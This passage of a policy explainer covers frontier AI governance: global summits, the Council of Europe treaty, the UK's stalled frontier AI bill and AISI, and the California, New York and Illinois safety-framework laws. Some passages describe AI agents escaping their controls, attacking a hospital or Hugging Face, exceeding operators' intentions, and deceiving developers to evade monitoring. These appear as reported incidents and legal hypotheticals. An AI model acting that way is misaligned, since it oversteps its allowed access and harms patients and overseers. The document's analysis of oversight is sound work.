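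By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. None offered to go first, and the Future of Life Institute notes that all of them wanted competitors in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time.

### Paris and New Delhi

Governments had meanwhile become less interested in catastrophic risk. France and India led the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, which focused mainly on investment, access to AI, jobs and energy use. In the closing statement, governments noted the voluntary commitments made at Bletchley and Seoul but did not repeat the Bletchley warning of catastrophic harm.

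JD Vance, the US vice-president, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. He said "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future, and that too much regulation could kill a growing industry. He also suggested that when large AI companies ask for safety rules, governments should consider whether the rules would mainly protect them from competition. He did not dismiss every safety concern, but his priorities were very different from those of his predecessor, Kamala Harris.

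About 60 countries, including China, signed the Paris statement. The United States and the UK refused, apparently for different reasons. Vance had objected to heavy regulation and to international rules that burdened American companies. The British complaint was partly that the text was too weak. A government spokesperson said it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

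India held the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit. In a foreword to the safety report by Bengio and colleagues, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote that for India and other developing countries, safety was closely tied to inclusion and fair access to computing power and data. China had raised a similar concern about access in 2023. Vaishnaw also called the world's frameworks for managing AI risk "still immature".

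More than 80 countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, this time including the United States. It called for secure and trustworthy AI and promoted voluntary projects, but contained no enforceable requirements for frontier developers. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. Companies also made new voluntary commitments to share data on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. These commitments had little to do with the dangers companies had discussed in Seoul.

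The summit declaration that the United States signed in 2026 was therefore much vaguer than the one it signed in 2023. The joint declaration that Canada signed in November 2026 used stern language about safety again, but the United States did not sign it.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

Governments agreed on one treaty about AI in these years. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit. The United States, the UK, the EU and Israel signed it on the day it opened for signature that September, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025.

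Countries that join the treaty must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democratic institutions and the rule of law. They must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks, and give people a way to complain when an AI system seriously affects their rights. They must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. The treaty covers discrimination and privacy in detail but doesn't mention biological weapons or a loss of human control over AI.

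It also leaves out much of what a frontier developer does:

- **Private companies.** The treaty's duties apply to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, a country can either apply the same duties or take "other appropriate measures".
- **National security.** A country need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, though these must still comply with international law. National defence is excluded altogether.
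- **Research and development.** The treaty does not cover systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

If an AI agent escaped during a company's internal tests and broke into a hospital's records, the treaty might apply, because the test would have affected people's privacy. If the agent only copied itself to a rented server, the research exemption would probably cover the test. Even in the hospital case, the treaty would require the state to respond, and the company would have to do only what national law required.

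The treaty enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it. Too few had done so by the end of 2025. Once it is in force, countries must report to a conference of the parties on what they have done to implement it. The conference can discuss problems and make recommendations, but it cannot fine a country or a company.

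### The UN panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025. The 40 experts on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI summarise research on AI's risks and benefits in an annual report. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments and others, and the Assembly scheduled its first meeting for Geneva in July 2026.

The scientific panel is closest to the UN's climate panel, one of the three models that Guterres named in 2023. The Assembly told the experts to make their reports relevant to policy without recommending particular policies. The experts cannot inspect a laboratory or require a company to answer questions.

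The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The United States, which objected to global governance, thus opposed the appointments even though the panel can only advise.

### Which of these texts bind AI companies

The table applies the five conditions for a binding obligation to each text, from the point of view of a frontier developer.

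| Text | Duty-holder | Specific duty | Authority | Consequence | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul company commitments | The 20 signatories | Partly: publish a framework, but choose the thresholds | None | None | As a voluntary promise |
| Seoul ministerial statement | No company | None | None | None | No legal force |
| Paris and New Delhi declarations | No company | None | None | None | No legal force |
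| Council of Europe treaty | States | Partly: states choose how to cover private companies | National bodies, if a state gives them the power | Only under national law | Requires five ratifications |
| UN panel and dialogue | No company | None | None | None | Advisory bodies created in 2025 |

None of them meets all five. The Seoul commitments come closest on the duty, because they include a promise to stop, but they have no enforcing authority and no penalty for breaking them. The treaty will bind the states that ratify it once it is in force, but it requires little on the dangers that leaders warned of in 2023. The safety framework has had more legal influence than either text, because legislators in California and New York have since made it compulsory for large developers (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*).

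## The United Kingdom: a promised law that has not come

The UK hosted the first AI safety summit and co-hosted the second, but it has no law on frontier models. Its governments have accepted since February 2024 that it will eventually need one. None of the three prime ministers in office since then (Rishi Sunak, Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham) has introduced a bill.

### From the white paper to an admission

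In March 2023 Sunak's government published a white paper, a policy document that often comes before a bill, but it proposed no AI act. Instead, the government asked existing regulators to apply five principles in their own fields. MPs listed these a year later in *Governance of AI* as safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to challenge decisions and get redress. Ministers thought they might later require regulators by law to take account of the principles, but that duty would not have applied to AI companies.

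This approach suits AI with a specific use. A medicines regulator, for example, can examine a tool that reads hospital scans. But no British regulator was responsible for examining a general-purpose model before anyone had put it to a specific use.

The government built up expertise on those models instead of passing a law about them. It created a taskforce with £100 million in April 2023, and in November it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which Sunak had promised in his speech before the Bletchley summit.

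On 6 February 2024, in its response to comments on the white paper, the government admitted that AI would "ultimately require legislative action in every country", once people understood the risks better. It said ministers would consider a law only if they lost confidence that all the relevant companies would keep their voluntary promises, and if existing powers could not deal with the danger.

Evidence on the first point came within four months, when the House of Commons science committee found that AISI had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release, as Rowe reports in *MPs on AI*. The committee asked the next government to name any developer that refused. In remarks reproduced by Wired-Gov, its chair, Greg Clark, said that companies had agreed at Bletchley to submit new models to AISI. That was a generous reading of the Bletchley statement on testing, which was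 so vague that people could disagree about whether anyone had broken it.

### Labour's promise and its postponements

Labour won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The new government was more cautious in the King's Speech of 17 July, which set out its plans for the session of Parliament. It said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for these developers, but it listed no AI bill that day.

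In November 2024 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the law would come in 2025. It would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn AISI into a body at arm's length from ministers. This modest plan would have closed the gap the MPs had found.

The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill. They had meant to publish it before Christmas, but unnamed Labour sources said ministers now wanted to align with the new Trump administration. Officially, the government remained committed to legislation. In June the Guardian reported that Kyle wanted a larger bill in the next session, covering copyright as well as safety, which meant a delay of at least a year. Peers had just spent weeks fighting the government over whether AI companies could train models on copyrighted work.

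By January 2026 ministers were stressing the laws that Britain already had. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister and later minister for AI, pointed out in a written answer to an MP that rules on data protection, competition, equality and online safety already applied to AI systems, and that AISI complemented them (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). His answer was close to the 2023 white paper's position. The next session of Parliament began that year, but no frontier AI bill had appeared by the end of November.

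The reasons for delay had therefore changed several times, from scientific uncertainty to relations with Washington, then copyright, then the adequacy of existing law. Some were reasonable, but they are not very consistent with each other. A short bill could have made testing agreements binding without settling the copyright dispute.

The manifesto sentence that promised binding regulation also promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes, and Labour kept the second promise. The ban was easier to write because everyone could recognise the harm and the offender was usually a person in Britain.

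### What AISI can and cannot do

Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after Britain refused to sign the Paris summit statement. He said the institute would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The change narrowed the institute's work on everyday harms more than its work on catastrophic risk, and gave it no new legal powers.

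AISI tests models, suggests safeguards, publishes research and advises ministers. According to Narayan's statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), it had more than 100 technical specialists by October 2026. But it can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

Suppose AISI's biologists find, a week before launch, that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, while the developer's own tests suggest that it can't. AISI can show the company its results, recommend better filters and warn the prime minister, but it can't order the company to delay the launch. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the general point in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the government and a company disagree about safety.

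In practice, companies have cooperated far more than they did in 2024. A minister told the Commons in May 2026 that AISI was one of the few labs in the world to have worked with all the frontier companies before they deployed models, including with Anthropic on Mythos (Westminster Brief).

That access was less secure than it sounded. Narayan told Parliament in October that officials had spent the previous few weeks working with the labs and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. They succeeded, and AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, among others. A legal right to test would have strengthened Britain's position in those talks, but it might not have settled them, because the companies and most of their computers are abroad. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) describes the institute as treading "a delicate path" while calls for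 regulation grow.

### The pressure of 2026

AI agents caused a series of incidents in the summer of 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough or whether he was considering new legal requirements. In the letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she also asked what companies had to report after such an incident.

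Three days later, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all reported cases of agents going beyond what their operators intended. He also cited AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The newest models were ahead of that trend, which is about a fivefold increase per year.

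On 14 September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for immediate action in its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee, drawn from both houses of Parliament, was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and redress, but one of its findings also matters for frontier models. It found that developers had far too much freedom to pass legal liability on to the businesses that use their systems, even though those businesses are often less able to spot or prevent a danger. This weakens the argument that existing law is enough, because much of that law applies to whoever uses the AI.

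Narayan did not commit himself. On 23 September he wrote to Liam Byrne, the chair of the business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). Two weeks later, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover.

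A private member's bill on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people, also dates from September. Individual MPs or peers introduce such bills, and few become law unless the government supports them or finds time for them. Narayan did not take up the superintelligence bill when he set out the government's plans on 12 October.

### A cyber bill with an AI clause

Those plans relied partly on the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which had been in Parliament since November 2025 and was meant to protect essential services such as health, energy and water. Narayan said he was considering how it could also deal with loss of control, for instance by having organisations report near misses.

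The government then tabled a new clause. Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and impose sanctions if they refused. On this reading, AI companies could fall under the bill through their customers. For example, a developer could count as a critical supplier if an energy company relied on its model.

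Smith opposes the clause and reads it broadly. Even on that reading, the clause would not cover a developer that used its most capable model only in its own laboratory, because that developer would not be supplying an essential service. But Smith's complaint about procedure is fair, because the government introduced the clause at the last main stage for amendments, which left Parliament little time to examine a large new power.

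On 24 November the Commons considered changes made by the House of Lords, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). On 30 November the government was still promising to pass the bill. At that point the clause, whose scope is still uncertain, did not bind any AI developer.

### The committee's ten gaps

Byrne's committee opened a long-term inquiry in October. At the first hearing, former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave, and representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then had to respond (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

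On 18 November the committee published *Guardrails for growth*, which identifies ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. The table gives examples of what each gap could allow.

| Gap | Example of the problem |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and risks | Each company decides how much danger the public should accept |
| No statutory power to get access to models | A developer refuses to let AISI test a model |
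| No independent verification of safety claims | Ministers have to trust a company's own test results |
| Weak controls on training, containment and internal use | A company runs a dangerous model in its laboratory with poor security |
| No proof of safety before release | A developer launches a model after a few quick tests |
| No mandatory incident reporting | A company keeps an agent's escape secret |
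| No power to restrict or halt deployment | A model stays on sale after AISI finds a serious danger |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | A developer publishes model weights that nobody can take back |
| Inadequate liability and redress | A hospital that an agent attacked cannot recover its losses |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | An engineer who reports a danger loses their job |

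EU law already addresses three of these gaps: access to models, incident reporting and the power to halt deployment. Like Britain, the EU still leaves companies to decide how much risk is acceptable. The British committee wanted the government, accountable to Parliament, to make that decision.

It recommended measures for each gap and set out five approaches that it thought would have to work together:

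- targeted laws against known risks
- a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm
- digital rights, with remedies for people whose rights are breached
- criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm
- international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety.

The duty to prevent harm would be the largest change. British workplace safety law already requires employers to do what is reasonably practicable to keep people safe, even where no regulation mentions the particular machine. A similar duty on AI developers would cover new dangers without Parliament having to predict them. But a company might not know whether its tests were good enough until a regulator or court decided, perhaps after an accident. Targeted rules, such as a deadline for reporting incidents, are clearer but go out of date sooner, so the committee has good reason to want both a general duty and targeted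 rules.

The government normally has two months to answer a select committee's report, so its formal reply is due in January 2027. The prime minister took up some of the report's ideas much sooner.

### Burnham and the Manchester Compact

On 30 November, Andy Burnham told the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of other Commons committees, that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which systems could improve themselves without human direction. He read from a letter AISI had sent him the day before. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Byrne (2026) published a transcript of their exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

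Like Sunak in 2023, Burnham said he didn't want to alarm anyone, but he treated loss of control as something governments had to deal with in the coming year. He added that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. Burnham wants its members to agree to a "Manchester Compact" built on four principles, which the Prime Minister's Office set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

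1. **Control.** AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. **Transparency.** Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
3. **Verification.** Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. Burnham suggested that these experts might work inside the labs.
4. **AI for good.** Developers build AI for purposes such as science and medicine and keep it away from people who would misuse it.

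The second and third principles closely match two of the committee's gaps, and Byrne welcomed them. The first is harder to turn into a duty because it requires that somebody can step in but does not specify whether that is the company, a regulator or a minister. If only the company could step in, the situation would be much the same as now.

The compact is also only a proposal. G20 leaders usually issue non-binding declarations, and Burnham called his principles the start of a conversation. AISI is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami.

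At home, Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The Budget had already provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defence and protecting public services. He did not announce a frontier AI bill. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), he had indicated that international principles should come first.

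### Whether Britain should wait

The government's best argument is that Britain has little control over the companies concerned. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and anyone can download an open-weight model from abroad. In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said that such models "make it impossible to be an isolated island". A strict British law might lead companies to launch elsewhere first, leaving British firms without the best tools for finding flaws in their own software.

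Some evidence supports that fear. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. But the UK's figure was 7% without any frontier AI law. The EU has one, along with other strict rules on technology companies, and its figure was only four percentage points higher. A narrow British law would probably raise the UK's figure by less than that.

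Burnham also told the UN in September that he hopes Britain can be an "honest broker" between the United States, China and the EU. That role might be harder if Britain had just fined an American company. Either way, the plan depends on the United States. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that President Trump had told the same meeting hours earlier that he would resist attempts to rein in AI. If the United States refuses to sign a compact with real obligations, Britain will have waited for an agreement that does not cover most of the leading developers.

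Narayan also argues that laws achieve little without experts to enforce them. In his October speech he recalled that early laws to protect children in textile mills had little effect until the government created a factory inspectorate in 1833. He promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but not to "look to law alone". He is right about the need for experts, and AISI's expertise is a real advantage over governments that have rules but few people able to test a model. But his example also supports his critics, since an act of Parliament gave the factory inspectors the right to enter a mill, while AISI still has to ask developers for access to their models.

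The case for waiting is strongest on questions that one country cannot answer well by itself, such as how much risk is acceptable or when the whole industry should slow down. Parliament could pass other measures without a global agreement. It could require companies that sell models in Britain to give AISI access before release and to report serious incidents, roughly as Kyle proposed in 2024. It could also protect whistleblowers who work in Britain. Such a law would give other governments an example, and ministers could amend it later to match whatever the G20 agreed.

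After any G20 compact, an AI bill would still have to pass through Parliament. The cyber bill had already spent more than a year there by the end of November 2026. If the G20 agreed to a compact in late 2027 and an AI bill then took as long, Britain would have no law on frontier models before the end of 2028.

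## California, New York and Illinois: the first US statutes

California, New York and Illinois have statutes that require the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks. In Seoul, companies had only promised to publish them. California's statute has been in force since 1 January 2026, and the other two start to apply on 1 January 2027. The US Congress had passed no frontier AI law by December 2026, and Britain has put off its own until other countries agree on principles.

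### SB 1047 and its veto

California first tried something much stricter. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train, and it contained all four kinds of duty:

- A developer had to publish a safety protocol and report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours (disclose).
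- It had to test whether a model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. From 2026 an outside auditor would have checked its compliance every year (assess).
- It had to take reasonable care to prevent such harm, and protect the model from theft (mitigate).
- Before training began, it needed a way to shut down the model and every copy under its control. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm (stop).

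Critics called the shutdown requirement a "kill switch". *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the requirement as one of the bill's most controversial provisions and notes that it went well beyond anything EU negotiators had considered for the AI Act.

The bill would also have let the attorney general sue a developer whose breach led to death, injury or property damage. The attorney general could have sought damages and a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30% for later breaches. For a model that took $200 million of computing power to train, the maximum penalty would have been $20 million for a first breach and $60 million for a later one. The attorney general would have had to show that the developer had broken one of its duties under the bill, not just that its model had caused harm.

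Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, after heavy lobbying by technology companies. In his veto message he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he thought a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because a small specialised model might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict rules regardless of how people used a model, even for basic tasks. He wanted any law to rest on better evidence about what AI systems could do.

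The first two reasons are hard to reconcile with Newsom's signing of SB 53 exactly a year later. That bill has the same compute threshold and also applies regardless of how people use a model. The first bill's strict duties and large penalties were probably the greater obstacle, since SB 53 left most of them out.

### From the expert report to SB 53

Newsom asked a group of academics for the evidence he wanted. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, focused mainly on transparency. It recommended that companies report incidents and disclose how they manage risks, that outside experts evaluate models, and that the law protect whistleblowers. It called this approach "trust but verify," in which companies design their own safety practices and the government gets enough information to check them.

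On 9 July Wiener expanded a smaller bill, SB 53, to turn these recommendations into law (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Legislators then narrowed it to satisfy opponents. Their main changes, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, were to remove independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and to raise the revenue threshold for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million. They also took away the attorney general's power to update the definition of a covered developer. But they widened the definition of a catastrophe, from more than 100 deaths in an earlier version (shown in the committee's previous analysis) to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in the final law.

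| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Published safety document | Yes | Yes |
| Ability to shut the model down | Yes | No |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | No |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
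| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes, mainly for safety staff |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

### Who and what SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). If a company uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations in initial training and another 2 × 10²⁵ in fine-tuning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law covers the model, even though initial training alone was below the threshold.

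Most of the duties apply only to "large frontier developers", defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue. A start-up with $200 million in revenue and a model above the threshold must still publish basic information about the model and report incidents. But the act's civil penalty applies only to large developers, so the start-up's reporting duties do not meet the condition on consequences.

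The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

1. Give expert-level help in making or releasing a CBRN weapon.
2. Carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
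3. Evade the control of its developer or user.

These are close to the dangers leaders described in 2023, and the legislature mentioned AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control in its findings. But the second item is narrower than the warnings. If a criminal gang directed a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, people would be overseeing the model, so on a literal reading the attack would not count. Rishi Sunak had warned of this kind of criminal use. The definition also leaves out damage that builds up through thousands of separate frauds.

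### What SB 53 requires

A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it handles ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside evaluators, the security of model weights and the risks from models it uses internally. This requirement made a voluntary practice mandatory. The legislature explained that the major developers already published such frameworks, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

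The developer must also comply with its framework. If a company writes that outside biologists will test every model before release and then releases one without the tests, California's attorney general can sue it for up to $1 million. Under the Seoul commitments, it would only have broken a promise. The company can still change its framework, as Anthropic did about pausing, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

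The statute does not include the Seoul promise to hold back a dangerous model. A company must explain in its framework how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model, but the law does not specify what the company must decide.

Besides writing its framework, a large developer must publish a transparency report with each new model, summarising its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The developer can redact trade secrets and information whose release would harm security, but must explain the redactions where possible. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how well it follows its framework, though the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

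Developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. This goes further than European law, which is unclear about models that a company never intends to sell. But like the interim reporting rule in Biden's order, the duty covers only assessments that a company has made.

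The law forbids developers to punish or silence employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to each person who uses it. These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports critics' objections to late amendments that narrowed the group. An engineer on another team who found a dangerous result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations. This leaves a gap, because a company can create a serious danger without breaking any law.

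### New York and Illinois follow

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York soon used it as one. New York's legislature had passed the stricter Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025). It also allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

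Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to change it. She objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced most of the text with California's wording, removed the ban on releases and cut the maximum penalties by 90%.

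The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* kept some features of its own. It creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to run the law, funded by the developers. The office can write further rules on reporting and publication, so it could ask for more detail without a new statute. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York until it has filed a statement of who owns and runs the company. The office does not judge whether the model is safe, so this requirement is not a safety licence. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

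Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The act brought back the independent audit that California and New York had dropped. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside firm every year to check whether it complies with the rules on frameworks and transparency. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

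The three laws use the same definitions of a frontier model, a large developer and catastrophic risk. They differ mainly on the points in this table.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
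| Deadline if lives are in danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Summaries of internal-use risks | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the agency accepts |
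| Ownership statement | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | Not in SB 53 | None | Yearly |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### One incident under the three laws

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue sells a model above the compute threshold in all three states. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, the developer learns that an agent running inside the company has escaped its controls and disabled a Chicago hospital's computers, injuring several patients and endangering others. This is a "critical safety incident" under all three laws because a loss of control has caused bodily injury.

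1. By 9 a.m. on Tuesday 2 March, the company must tell an appropriate authority, such as the Chicago police, because lives are at risk.
2. By 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March, it must report to the New York office, and to the emergency management agency and attorney general in Illinois.
3. By 16 March, it must report to California's Office of Emergency Services.

If the company tells nobody, each state's attorney general can sue it for up to $1 million for a first violation. The three states' maximums total $3 million, or 0.15% of the company's revenue. The EU's maximum fine for a company of this size would be about $60 million. If the company hid a second incident, the state maximums would add up to $7 million.

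None of the three laws lets an official order the company to shut the agent down. The New York and Illinois laws give the injured patients no new right to sue, although the patients could still sue under ordinary liability law. The public might learn very little, since the reports are exempt from freedom-of-information requests and the states will publish only anonymised summaries.

Now suppose that the agent steals customer records and nobody is hurt. The company would probably have nothing to report, because loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, or if the harm reaches the catastrophic threshold. The same conditions apply if hackers steal the model's weights, whereas signatories of the EU's Code must report such a theft within five days. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases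 catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

This gap mattered in 2026, when SB 53 did not cover the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, as Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Wiener called the choice of a narrower law a mistake. New York and Illinois copied California's definition of an incident almost word for word, so their laws would probably not have covered the attack either.

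### California's first year

By December 2026, only California's duties met all five conditions for a binding obligation, and only for large developers. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, does not appear to have sought a penalty under SB 53 by then. That is only weak evidence that companies complied, because outsiders cannot see the incident reports or the summaries about internal models.

The first official figures are due by 1 January 2027. The Office of Emergency Services must summarise the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. The Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. Only the legislature can change them, so the compute threshold could become outdated.

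*Trust but Verify*, a report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, examines how California should carry out the law. It identifies several open questions, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework has to be, and how officials should sort urgent incident reports from minor ones. The answers will decide how much the law achieves. For example, if the state accepts a framework that covers each of the ten subjects in one sentence, other companies will have little reason to write more.

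Singer and colleagues also want California to develop more capacity to evaluate models and to make sure that the government hears about serious incidents. They raise a danger that SB 53 does not address directly, which is that AI could fully automate AI research and so improve itself very quickly. They regard the law as only a first step, even though they are close to the people they advise. Since working on the report, one of them has joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic.

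By mid-September 2026, Governor Newsom had begun to add to California's AI law by signing legislation on independent audits, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

### A patchwork of rules

Many critics think states should not regulate frontier AI at all. Adam Thierer argued for a single national framework in testimony to Congress (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*) and warned that states were importing European-style regulation. President Trump made a similar case in a December 2025 executive order that aimed to challenge state AI laws in court. A law firm's analysis, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), gives an example of the problem with separate state laws: New York requires an incident report within 72 hours, and California requires one within 15 days.

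A company can easily manage this difference by reporting to every state within 72 hours, which meets both deadlines. Because the laws share definitions, it can also write one framework for all three states. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that the three laws share the same main elements of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the result a de facto national standard.

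All three laws also allow a developer to meet at least its incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal standard that the state has approved. Illinois will accept only a standard that also requires independent audits. Pritzker said that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation" but that they had been unwilling to do so, the Daily Herald reported.

The objection is therefore fairly weak against the current laws, but it could become stronger if New York's office wrote detailed rules that conflict with another state's, or if ten more states each required a different kind of audit. Michigan and Massachusetts already have their own bills, according to CSIS.

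### Disclosure without a safety standard

People who want stricter rules and people who want none have both complained that the laws do not define what counts as safe. An industry representative quoted in Kiowa County Press' *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* called California's bill "untethered to measurable standards". The Assembly committee accepted this description in its earlier analysis of SB 53, explaining that developers only had to set out whether and how they managed catastrophic risks.

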